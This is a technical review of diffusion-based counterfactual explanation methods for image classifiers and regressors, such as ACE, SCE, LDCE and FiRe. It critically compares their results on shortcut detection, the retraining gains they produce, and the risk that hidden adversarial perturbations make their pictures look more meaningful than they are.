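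Square is easy for a generative model to learn because its pictures vary only in the two brightness values and the square's horizontal and vertical position. A denoiser can learn this manifold far more accurately than that of human faces, so the filter may contribute less on photographs. The study includes no ablation on faces or tissue.

### Repairing a classifier that uses a shortcut

The other test measures whether counterfactuals help fix a classifier. It uses counterfactual knowledge distillation, a procedure from *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues.) A teacher, either a person or a program, compares each original image with its counterfactual and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed.

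Suppose a classifier has learned to predict "smiling" from a copyright tag. Given a serious face without a tag, the method may add a tag and leave the mouth unchanged. The classifier then predicts "smiling", but the teacher still labels the face "serious". The procedure adds this picture, called a false counterfactual, to the training data with the label "serious". After retraining on enough such pictures, the classifier should stop using the tag. If the method had added a real smile, the counterfactual would be true and would reveal no mistake. The 2023 version added true counterfactuals to the training data with their new label, while later versions discard them.

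Bender and colleagues replaced the human teacher with an oracle, which on Camelyon17, for example, can be a network that learned from data without the shortcut. They then measured accuracy on test data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}.$$

A gain of 100% would remove every error, and a negative gain means that retraining made the classifier worse.

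On the copyright tag task with a ResNet-18, ACE's counterfactuals produced a gain of 37.8% and SCE's produced 69.6%. With the ViT, the gains were 16.0% and 30.9%. ACE's counterfactuals thus contain usable information about the tag, even though only 19% of its attempts succeeded on both classifiers. SCE's gain fell by more than half when the ViT replaced the ResNet-18, although the study describes its performance as fairly stable across architectures. The gains for ACE and SCE were 7.0% and 22.0% on Camelyon17, and 0.0% and 93.4% on Square. DiME and FastDiME mostly did worse than ACE, with gains of 3.0% and 8.3% on the tag task with a ResNet-18, though FastDiME reached 16.3% on Camelyon17.

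This test has an important advantage over NA because its final measure is accuracy on real pictures. An invisible perturbation that fools two classifiers can raise NA, but adding images with that perturbation to the training data under their old labels does not teach the classifier to ignore a copyright tag. This is a small amount of adversarial training, which may have some effect but is unlikely to remove a particular shortcut.

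The gain still doesn't measure whether a person would understand the counterfactual. The oracle only has to recognise that the face is still serious, and a retrained network might learn from a tag too faint for a person to see. The gain also depends only on mistakes. The procedure discards true counterfactuals, so correctly showing that a classifier relies on smiles would not raise an explainer's gain.

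In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) tested whether the teacher's judgement matters or any extra pictures would help. On Square, the classifier improved when the teacher was an oracle, a human or a program that knew where the relevant feature was, but it fell to chance when the teacher decided at random. So the benefit comes from correct feedback on the counterfactuals, not merely from more data.

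### Later comparisons

The same paper repeated the comparison of explainers with 1,000 training pictures and a strong shortcut. On the copyright-tag task, ACE raised average accuracy from 51.4% to 79.4%, about the same as SCE's 79.6%. SCE also raised accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5% on Square and from 55.3% to 78.7% on Camelyon17, while ACE did not improve the classifier on either. This fits the idea that ACE works best when the shortcut is small and confined to one place.

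Two papers from 2026 also test ACE. Both introduce a faster method that edits a network's internal representation of the picture instead of attacking the classifier. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) used Square and a blond-hair task in which gender matched the label for 98% of the training pictures. On the hair task, 26.5% of ACE's attempts succeeded on both classifiers, against 92.0% for SCE. Yet the gains from retraining were nearly equal, at 19.9% for ACE and 23.4% for SCE, so NA and flip rate poorly predict how useful the counterfactuals will be.

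*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest comparison. NA was 58.4% for ACE and 93.4% for SCE on Square, 32.7% and 96.5% on blond hair, and 33.6% and 78.9% on Camelyon17. The table below lists the gains from all four papers, with ACE's before the slash and SCE's after it. The October 2025 figures are converted from the published accuracies.

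| Shortcut | June 2025 | October 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag | 37.8% / 69.6% | 57.6% / 58.0% | – | – |
| Background in Square | 0.0% / 93.4% | 0.0% / 88.8% | 0.0% / 88.8% | 38.8% / 90.6% |
| Hospital in Camelyon17 | 7.0% / 22.0% | 0.0% / 52.3% | – | 7.4% / 22.2% |
| Gender with blond hair | – | – | 19.9% / 23.4% | about 7% / 23.4% |

SCE leads in every comparison, but the size of its lead varies greatly. ACE's latest result on Square is an average over four runs, with a standard deviation of 38.8 points, as large as the average. Two runs with no gain and two with a gain of about 78% would produce these figures. A single run can therefore be very misleading, and most of these tasks were run only once. FastDiME's results on Square varied even more, from a slight loss in June 2025 to a gain of about 76% in October.

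The choice of second classifier matters too. On Camelyon17, the 2026 figures for ACE and DiME imply the same flip rates as in 2025, so the team may have scored the same pictures with a new imitation classifier. ACE's NA rose from 29.2% to 33.6% and DiME's from 44.6% to 53.2%, while SCE's fell from 100% to 78.9%. SCE's flip rate also changed slightly, so its pictures were probably not all the same. Still, SCE's 21-point drop adds to the suspicion that the original test favoured it.

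In the 2026 comparison, the older methods ran with their published default settings. This may put ACE at a disadvantage, since its developers adjusted the noise level and distance penalty for each dataset, and none of their datasets resembled Square or Camelyon17. Bender is an author of all four papers, each of which compares ACE with a method from his own group. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found counterfactual retraining the most consistently effective of several ways to correct shortcuts, but this study is also from Bender's group and compares correction methods rather than explainers. They warn that choosing the best model becomes unreliable when validation data contain very few counterexamples to the shortcut.

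*Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) has extended the group's NA measure to counterfactuals for graphs, but the group has also become more critical of it. Bender, Kunz and colleagues now warn that a pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would get a perfect NA. They examined every method's results on 16 randomly chosen faces. ACE flipped the classifier's prediction for most of them through faint, low-contrast changes, which agrees with its low NA. SCE often flipped the prediction by painting masks and textures that do not belong on a face, yet its NA on this task was 96.5%. Bender, Kunz and colleagues therefore put more weight on the gain from retraining, and they propose a blinded study in which people would judge unfiltered counterfactuals from every method.

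## How have later methods changed the attack or the filter?

ACE uses the classifier's gradient unchanged and relies on the denoiser to remove its adversarial part. Other methods screen the gradient first, penalise certain changes, or replace the slow denoising chain. Their images often look better than ACE's and flip the classifier's decision more often. But nearly all the papers measure only realism, closeness to the original and flip rate, and an image with a hidden perturbation can score well on all three.

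### Adding a robust classifier's gradient

The year before ACE, Augustin and colleagues published Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations (DVCE), which steers the denoising of a half-noised picture, as DiME does. At each step, DVCE estimates the clean picture with a single pass of the diffusion model and computes the classifier's gradient on that estimate. This steering was not enough to prevent invisible changes when the classifier was a Swin transformer, a modern image network, trained without adversarial training. In one example, the classifier's confidence that a ladybug was a weevil rose to 0.99 while the picture hardly changed.

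DVCE solves this by consulting a second classifier that has had adversarial training. Let $v$ be the gradient of the target class's log-probability for the classifier under study, and $w$ the same gradient for the robust classifier. If the angle between them is at most 30°, DVCE follows $w$. If the angle is larger, it follows

$$u = \cos 30^\circ\, \frac{v}{\|v\|} + \sin 30^\circ\, \frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|},$$

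where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$. Geometrically, the method draws a cone around $v$ and moves $w$ to the nearest edge of the cone. The result is never more than 30° from $v$, so a small step in that direction always raises the confidence of the classifier under study. DVCE then rescales the direction to a fixed length.

The robust classifier may contribute most of the visible change, even though the formula gives it a weight of 0.5 and gives $v$, from the classifier under study, 0.87. An ordinary classifier's gradient is mostly noise, which the remaining denoising steps suppress. As a rough illustration, if those steps keep 23% of the noisy part, as in the CIFAR-10 measurements, and 90% of the robust part, as in the two-number picture, the ordinary classifier's contribution falls from 0.87 to 0.20, while the robust one's falls only from 0.5 to 0.45.

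*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (LDCE) makes the same objection and describes DVCE's pictures as confounded by the robust model. In the DVCE paper, Augustin and colleagues explained three ordinary classifiers and noticed that, for stupas and churches, the changes concentrated on roofs and towers for all three. They suggested that these structures are the most prominent feature for all three networks. However, the same robust ResNet-50 helped steer all three sets of pictures, so it could also be the reason for the similarity. Changing the robust model while keeping the explained classifier fixed would show how much the pictures depend on the robust model.

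The main measurements in the DVCE paper don't evaluate the cone, because Augustin and colleagues made them on a robust classifier, which doesn't need it. These measurements include a study in which 20 people found meaningful changes in 62.0% of DVCE's pictures, against 48.4% for a direct attack on the same classifier. For the cone, the paper has only example pictures and no test on a second classifier. SCE follows the gradient of an adversarially trained imitation of the classifier, which raises a similar question about which classifier's reasons a picture shows, but its developers did run a test on a second classifier.

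### Keeping the gradients that a diffusion model agrees with

LDCE replaces the robust classifier with knowledge that some diffusion models already contain. A model trained both with and without class labels can estimate how a picture should change to look more like class $c$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) - \nabla_x \log p(x),$$

and the right-hand side is proportional to the difference between the model's noise estimates without and with the label. The diffusion model thus acts as a classifier without any extra training.

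LDCE works on a compressed version of the picture, a small grid with a few numbers at each position. At every position, it measures the angle between the gradient of the classifier under study and the diffusion model's class gradient. Where the angle exceeds a threshold, LDCE sets the classifier's gradient to zero. It then rescales the remaining gradient to a fixed length and uses it to steer the denoising.

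In the LDCE experiments, following the classifier's gradient in the compressed space without a diffusion model produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes. With the diffusion model, LDCE produced the following results for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Method | Flip rate | FID | Split FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 84.0% | 23.9 | 29.0 |
| LDCE without screening | 98.4% | 21.7 | 27.1 |
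| LDCE, diffusion model with class labels | 83.1% | 14.0 | 19.3 |
| LDCE, diffusion model with text | 84.4% | 21.0 | 26.5 |

Screening lowered the flip rate by about 15 percentage points. LDCE rescales the gradient after screening it, so smaller steps can't explain the drop. The lost flips must have depended on parts of the gradient that the diffusion model did not associate with the target class. Some of those parts were probably adversarial, but others may have been real shortcuts. In the earlier example of watermarks on Granny Smith apples, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet may have learned the same association and let the watermark through, while one trained on other pictures might block it as irrelevant.

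The LDCE paper argues that its diffusion model's class gradient serves only as a filter, so the only direct influences on the picture are the classifier under study and the label-free part of the diffusion model. This describes the algorithm correctly, but filtering is also a strong influence. Suppose the classifier's gradient were pure noise, with three values at each of 4,096 positions, and the filter kept the positions where it lay within 45° of the diffusion model's class gradient. About 15% of the positions, or 600, would pass by chance, with an average cosine of 0.85 between the two gradients. If the gradients had equal lengths everywhere, the filtered noise would have a correlation of about 0.33 with the class gradient, compared with almost none for unfiltered noise. The filter would therefore turn a meaningless gradient into a push towards the target class as the diffusion model represents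 it.

A flip still shows that the classifier assigns the new picture to the target class, but it doesn't show that the features in the picture came from what the classifier has learned. The LDCE paper reports no test on a second classifier. Its best evidence comes from unaltered photographs. LDCE's counterfactuals suggested that a ResNet-50 misclassifies young bald eagles because they lack white heads, takes painted wooden spoons for maracas, and confuses closed-toe sandals with running shoes. The team then collected 50 photographs from the internet for each suspected error and found error rates of 88%, 74% and 48%. Adversarial perturbations can't explain these mistakes because the photographs were unaltered. Matching photographs without the suspected cause, such as photographs of adult eagles, would have shown how much the cause contributes.

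Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2025), in *DocVCE*, applied the same screening to scanned documents, with the three values per position and the 45° threshold used in the example above. Their preliminary experiments without screening had also produced adversarial examples. They added a way of finding out which changes are necessary:

1. Divide the counterfactual into four large patches and put the original pixels back in one of them.
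2. If the classifier still chooses the target class with nearly the same confidence, leave the original pixels there.
3. If not, undo the replacement, split the patch into four smaller ones and try again, down to patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

In one case, the first counterfactual turned a letter into a memo by changing the title, header and signature. Restoring patches of the original image showed that the new header alone was enough to change the classification. For a ConvNeXt network tested on a collection of business documents, restoring patches removed about three quarters of the total pixel change and lowered average confidence from 99.8% to 93.5%, while the flip rate stayed at 98.6%.

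This resembles the earlier proposal to restore only a person's original mouth, but a patch can contain both a visible header and a faint pattern, and the procedure keeps or removes them together. The order of the patches can also affect the result. If either of two changes would be enough on its own, the procedure restores the first one it tries and presents the other as the explanation. Saifullah and colleagues measured flip rate, confidence, closeness and realism, but did not check for leftover adversarial content.

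*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the diffusion model. The network first predicts concepts that people can name, and a user switches one on or off to control the new image. The classifier and the generator therefore use the same concepts by design. But this approach explains a model built for the purpose, so it cannot explain the decisions of a classifier that a hospital already owns.

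### Limiting the attack to one region

Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, also wanted to avoid a robust helper, because it may obscure what the classifier under study contributes. Their method, which they describe as pruning the adversarial gradient, removes parts of the gradient that are in the wrong place, without identifying whether those parts are adversarial.

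The method, called ECED, starts with a heat map of the pixels that matter most for the original class. Pixels above a threshold of 0.5 form the foreground, and the rest form the background. ECED then attacks the classifier through a diffusion model that works on compressed images, setting the gradient to zero in the background. Luu and colleagues prove that the pruned gradient is always less than 90° from the full one, so a small step still moves the classifier towards the target class. It would do so even if the foreground gradient were entirely adversarial.

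Their argument for pruning is indirect. They say that with less of the picture available, the attack needs more steps to flip the decision, so larger changes build up in the foreground and become visible. That may happen, but extra steps also give an adversarial pattern more time to build up.

ECED's results on ImageNet look strong. On the three animal pairs from the ACE paper, it changed an ordinary ResNet-50's prediction for 98.5% to 100% of the pictures, compared with 81% to 97% for the $\ell_2$ version of ACE. In one picture, a young cougar's face gained black stripes and spots while the grass and rocks stayed the same. The comparison on CelebA-HQ is harder to interpret because ECED's figures are for a VGG-16 and ACE's are for a DenseNet121. ACE had the better FID for smiles on that dataset, 3.21 against 7.56.

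ECED's diffusion model also receives a text prompt that names the target class. When an edit gives an Egyptian cat long fur, the change may come from the classifier's gradient, or the diffusion model may have added it because the prompt contains "Persian cat". The filter runs only five of 50 denoising steps, which limits how much the prompt can add. Running those steps with the prompt but without the classifier's gradient would measure the prompt's effect.

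ACE's stable-like backgrounds suggested that a classifier uses the setting. ECED restricts changes to regions chosen from a heat map, so it could reveal this only if the heat map had marked the background as important for "zebra". Luu and colleagues checked their counterfactuals with new heat maps, which highlighted the altered features. This is weak confirmation, because the same technique had decided where changes were allowed. They did not test the flips on a second classifier.

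### Leaving out features judged spurious

CECAS, the method of Qiao and colleagues, keeps ACE's filter but adds a penalty to the attack that discourages changes to spurious features. These are features that are correlated with the label but don't cause it, such as a beard in an age classifier.

To find them, Qiao and colleagues take the classifier's internal representation of a picture and train another network to split it into two parts. One part, $c$, should have as much influence on the label as possible. The other, $s$, should contain whatever else is needed to reconstruct the representation. A small classifier $g$ then learns to predict the label from $s$ alone. CECAS searches for

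$$\min_{x'} \; L\big(\theta, F_\tau(x'), y'\big) + \alpha\, L_S\big(g(s), g(s')\big),$$

where $s$ comes from the original picture, $s'$ from the changed one, and $L_S$ is a cross-entropy that grows as the two predictions move apart. The attack can therefore change the spurious part as long as $g$'s prediction stays the same. A separate attack with ACE's $\ell_1$ penalty supplies a mask, and a refinement stage restores the original pixels outside it.

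Qiao and colleagues assume that $c$ determines the label and that $s$ is independent of $c$, which conflicts with the purpose of the split. If both assumptions were true, $s$ would carry no information about the label, and $g$ could do no better than chance. A beard is a useful clue to age in the training data because it is not independent of the things that determine age. In practice, $g$ must be learning from whatever label information the split has left in $s$, which may not consist of shortcuts.

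The table compares CECAS with its developers' rerun of ACE. ACE's figure comes before the slash. Perceptual distance measures how different the new picture looks from the original, so lower is better.

| Task | Flip rate | FID | Perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 99.1% / 99.7% | 4.2 / 3.9 | 0.027 / 0.030 |
| CelebA, gender | 91.8% / 97.2% | 7.3 / 6.3 | 0.036 / 0.039 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 77.5% / 97.9% | 5.9 / 3.9 | 0.035 / 0.033 |
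| CelebA-HQ, age | 63.5% / 96.2% | 9.7 / 5.6 | 0.045 / 0.047 |
| Driving scenes | 99.9% / 99.5% | 9.5 / 15.3 | 0.032 / 0.045 |
| Sorrel horse to zebra | 76.7% / 93.3% | 77.8 / 72.3 | 0.167 / 0.047 |
| Cougar to cheetah | 76.7% / 100% | 108.7 / 102.6 | 0.181 / 0.047 |
| Persian to Egyptian cat | 80.0% / 83.3% | 139.7 / 134.9 | 0.153 / 0.047 |

CECAS has a better flip rate and FID than ACE except on driving scenes, where ACE does better on all three measures in the table. The animal results are consistent with samples of 30 pictures. If that was the sample size, the difference for cats comes from a single picture.

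The penalty probably isn't what raised the flip rates. Qiao and colleagues varied its weight $\alpha$ on CelebA smiles and found that the flip rate fell steadily as $\alpha$ grew. If the penalty makes flips harder, something else must explain CECAS's large advantage on CelebA-HQ. It may be the lack of a distance term in the first stage of CECAS, since ACE's attack includes one that penalizes every changed pixel. The weight also differs greatly between tasks, with $\alpha = 0.2$ for smiles on CelebA but only 0.01 on CelebA-HQ.

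Qiao and colleagues instead conclude from the falling flip rate that many flips at low values of $\alpha$ relied on spurious shortcuts. This is plausible, but almost any added restriction makes a search less successful. A penalty of the same size on randomly chosen parts of the representation would show how much of the fall is specific to shortcuts.

They accept that a classifier may rely on shortcuts, or spurious features, but argue for leaving these out of counterfactuals because changing them rarely gives people meaningful or useful advice and often produces artefacts. For example, for a driving classifier that chooses between "stop" and "go", they say that a counterfactual that alters the shape of a traffic sign is less informative than one that alters what the sign shows.

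This makes sense if the question is what would have to change in the world for "go" to be the right answer. But a counterfactual is supposed to explain the classifier, and a classifier that reacts to the shape of a sign has a fault that its owner needs to know about. If CECAS were applied to the earlier classifier that used a copyright tag to recognise smiles, and held the tag fixed, it might find that a very broad smile also flips the decision. The owner would then see a sensible explanation even though the classifier mostly relies on the tag. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, the split could fail, because the hospital predicts the label perfectly and might end up in the part judged causal.

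The penalty would be more useful if one ran the attack both with and without it. One could then look closely at the pictures whose classification flips only without the penalty, since these are the most likely to depend on a shortcut, but this requires showing people the pictures that CECAS is designed to avoid.

Qiao and colleagues did not test the flips on a second classifier. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can judge pictures, to score each method from 1 to 10 on four questions, one of which was whether the picture convincingly shows the target attribute. A low score on that question could reveal hidden perturbations, but the paper reports only the average of the four scores. The other three questions concern sparsity, closeness and realism, so an exact copy of the original would deserve 10 on each of them and 1 on the first, for an average of 7.75. A good average therefore doesn't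 rule out changes that nobody can see. CECAS and ACE each scored above 7.75 on only three of eight tasks.

### Replacing the denoising chain

To avoid ACE's slow chain of denoising steps, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, use a network that predicts the clean picture from a noisy one in a single pass. FiRe mixes the original $x$ with random noise $z$ once,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,z, \qquad t = 0.4,$$

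and then edits the noisy picture while the noise level stays the same. Relative to the picture, the noise has a standard deviation of $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$, or about 85/255. This is twice the illustrative level for ACE on CelebA and slightly below the level for CelebA-HQ.

Each of at most 15 steps works as follows:

1. Find the pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive, keep the largest connected area among them, and widen it slightly. For smiles, FiRe starts from the top 5% of pixels.
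2. Change the noisy picture inside this area, and inside the areas chosen in earlier steps, along the gradient for the target class. The gradient passes back through the one-step network.
3. Predict a clean picture from the result, and blend it with the original so that only the current area visibly changes.
4. Stop if the classifier gives the target class a probability of at least 0.85.

The last step prevents the unnecessary changes that ACE can make after the decision has flipped. The classifier also classifies the exact image the user will get, so no later refinement can undo the flip.

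FiRe made 1,000 counterfactuals for CelebA smiles in 6.4 minutes, about three times faster than MaskDiME. MaskDiME is a 2026 descendant of DiME and the strongest recent method in the comparison. ACE took well over two hours for 1,000 faces in the timing reported earlier, though on different hardware. FiRe first needs a one-step network for each dataset, and training it for CelebA took 20 hours on four large graphics cards.

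The next table gives FiRe's scores before the slash and those of the $\ell_1$ version of ACE after it. Higher is better for both COUT and the flip rate.

| Task | FID | Split FID | Attributes changed | Correlation difference | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 0.69 / 1.27 | 3.14 / 3.97 | 1.71 / 2.94 | 2.59 / 1.73 | 0.57 / 0.78 | 100% / 97.6% |
| CelebA, age | 0.73 / 1.45 | 3.29 / 4.12 | 1.81 / 3.20 | 3.43 / 2.94 | 0.54 / 0.72 | 100% / 96.2% |
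| CelebA-HQ, smile | 1.98 / 3.21 | 17.9 / 20.2 | 1.22 / 1.56 | 2.58 / 2.61 | 0.62 / 0.55 | 99.9% / 95.0% |
| CelebA-HQ, age | 3.02 / 5.31 | 18.6 / 21.7 | 1.46 / 1.53 | 4.72 / 5.40 | 0.55 / 0.40 | 99.9% / 95.0% |

FiRe's counterfactuals are more realistic than ACE's and change fewer attributes on every task. ACE scores better on correlation difference and COUT on ordinary CelebA. The 95.0% for ACE on CelebA-HQ matches the general minimum stated in the 2023 paper, so it is probably not a measurement.

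Much of FiRe's good FID comes from restoring original pixels. In an ablation on CelebA-HQ smiles, the basic version without masks had an FID of 19.13. Adding the masks and a guidance strength that adapts to the classifier's confidence lowered it to 3.47, and stopping early lowered it further to 1.98. The same bias probably helped ACE's scores, and the lower FID doesn't show whether the changed pixels contain a hidden pattern.

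FiRe may be more exposed to hidden patterns than ACE. Unlike ACE, it draws noise only once, and its one-step network adds none, so the attack works against a fixed, fully known function. Diffusion purification lost most of its protection in this situation. FiRe's small changes in a small area leave less room for an adversarial pattern, but 5% of a CelebA face is still about 2,500 colour values.

One result fits this worry, though it has other possible explanations. When Zeng and colleagues lowered the noise from $t = 0.4$ to 0.2, FiRe flipped fewer pictures (87.3%) but changed more attributes (3.16 on average, up from 1.22). They attribute the lower flip rate to there being less room for editing at low noise. That doesn't obviously explain the extra attribute changes. A weaker filter might explain them, because it could let through patterns that also disturb the network that recognises attributes.

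A simple check would be to add new noise to FiRe's finished pictures, denoise them and classify them again. Zeng and colleagues instead tested realism, sparsity and flip rate. They also used FiRe to remove pacemakers from chest X-rays for a classifier that used them as a shortcut, and the classifier's prediction flipped for every picture. The device disappears in the example pictures, which is encouraging, but the flip rate alone can't show that removing it caused the flips.

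### From classes to numbers

Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, adapted ACE to regressors, which are models that predict a number, such as a person's age, instead of a class. An attack on a classifier only has to cross a boundary, but for a regressor the user has to choose a target value, because the changes that make a 20-year-old's face look 40 may differ from those that make it look 80.

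If $r$ is the regressor and $\tilde y$ the chosen value, the adapted attack minimises

$$\big(r(F_\tau(x')) - \tilde y\big)^2$$

and stops when the prediction is within 0.05 of $\tilde y$, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. Ha and Bender kept ACE's filter and refinement but dropped the distance penalty, because with it the attack could not move the prediction far enough. In their main experiment on CelebA-HQ, they aimed for an age of 80 for young faces and 10 for old ones.

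A second method, tested for comparison, edits a compact code for the whole face in a diffusion autoencoder, a network that turns pictures into codes and back. The adapted ACE mostly altered texture, adding wrinkles or smoothing skin, while the autoencoder method also changed the shape of the face and added glasses or earrings.

Of the methods compared here, only this one had a direct numerical test for leftover adversarial content. Ha and Bender trained a second regressor with the same architecture and measured how far its predictions for the counterfactuals differed from the first regressor's. The average difference was 0.260 for the adapted ACE and 0.184 for the autoencoder. If 1 stands for 100 years, the two predicted ages for ACE's faces differed by 26 years on average.

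That gap is large, because Ha and Bender chose their stopping rule of 0.05 to match the typical error of such regressors on ordinary faces, so two of them should normally differ by no more than about 0.1. The attack seems to have pushed the first regressor's output to an age that the second often did not predict. Part of the gap may instead come from how the regressors were trained. The first reuses the fixed internal features of ACE's CelebA-HQ classifier and has only a new final layer, while training adjusted all the weights of the second. They may therefore respond to wrinkles differently, especially on faces pushed to extreme ages. Measuring their disagreement on real photographs of very young and very old people would show how much of the gap comes from the attack.

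The other scores reflect how much the faces had to change. FID was 30.9 for the adapted ACE and 26.7 for the autoencoder. The paper compares these with values of 1.45 and 2.08 for the original ACE, but those come from ordinary CelebA. The corresponding values for CelebA-HQ are 5.31 and 16.4, so the real gap is smaller than the paper's comparison suggests.

Ha and Bender then tested the effect of glasses without using the regressor's gradient. They added glasses to several faces with an image editor, and the predicted age rose by seven years on average. The editor could have altered other details around the eyes, but without access to the regressor, it could not have tailored a hidden pattern to it. They got the idea for this test from the autoencoder's pictures, not from ACE's.

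The adapted ACE did better on synthetic pictures of a red square on a grey background, where the regressor predicts how red the square is. Ha and Bender could measure the square's actual colour in the finished picture. On average it was 0.13 from the chosen value, against 0.167 for the autoencoder, and the background changed by only 0.012. Most of the requested change therefore appeared in the square's actual colour. ACE had failed on nearly every picture in Bender and colleagues' Square test, where it still had its distance penalty.
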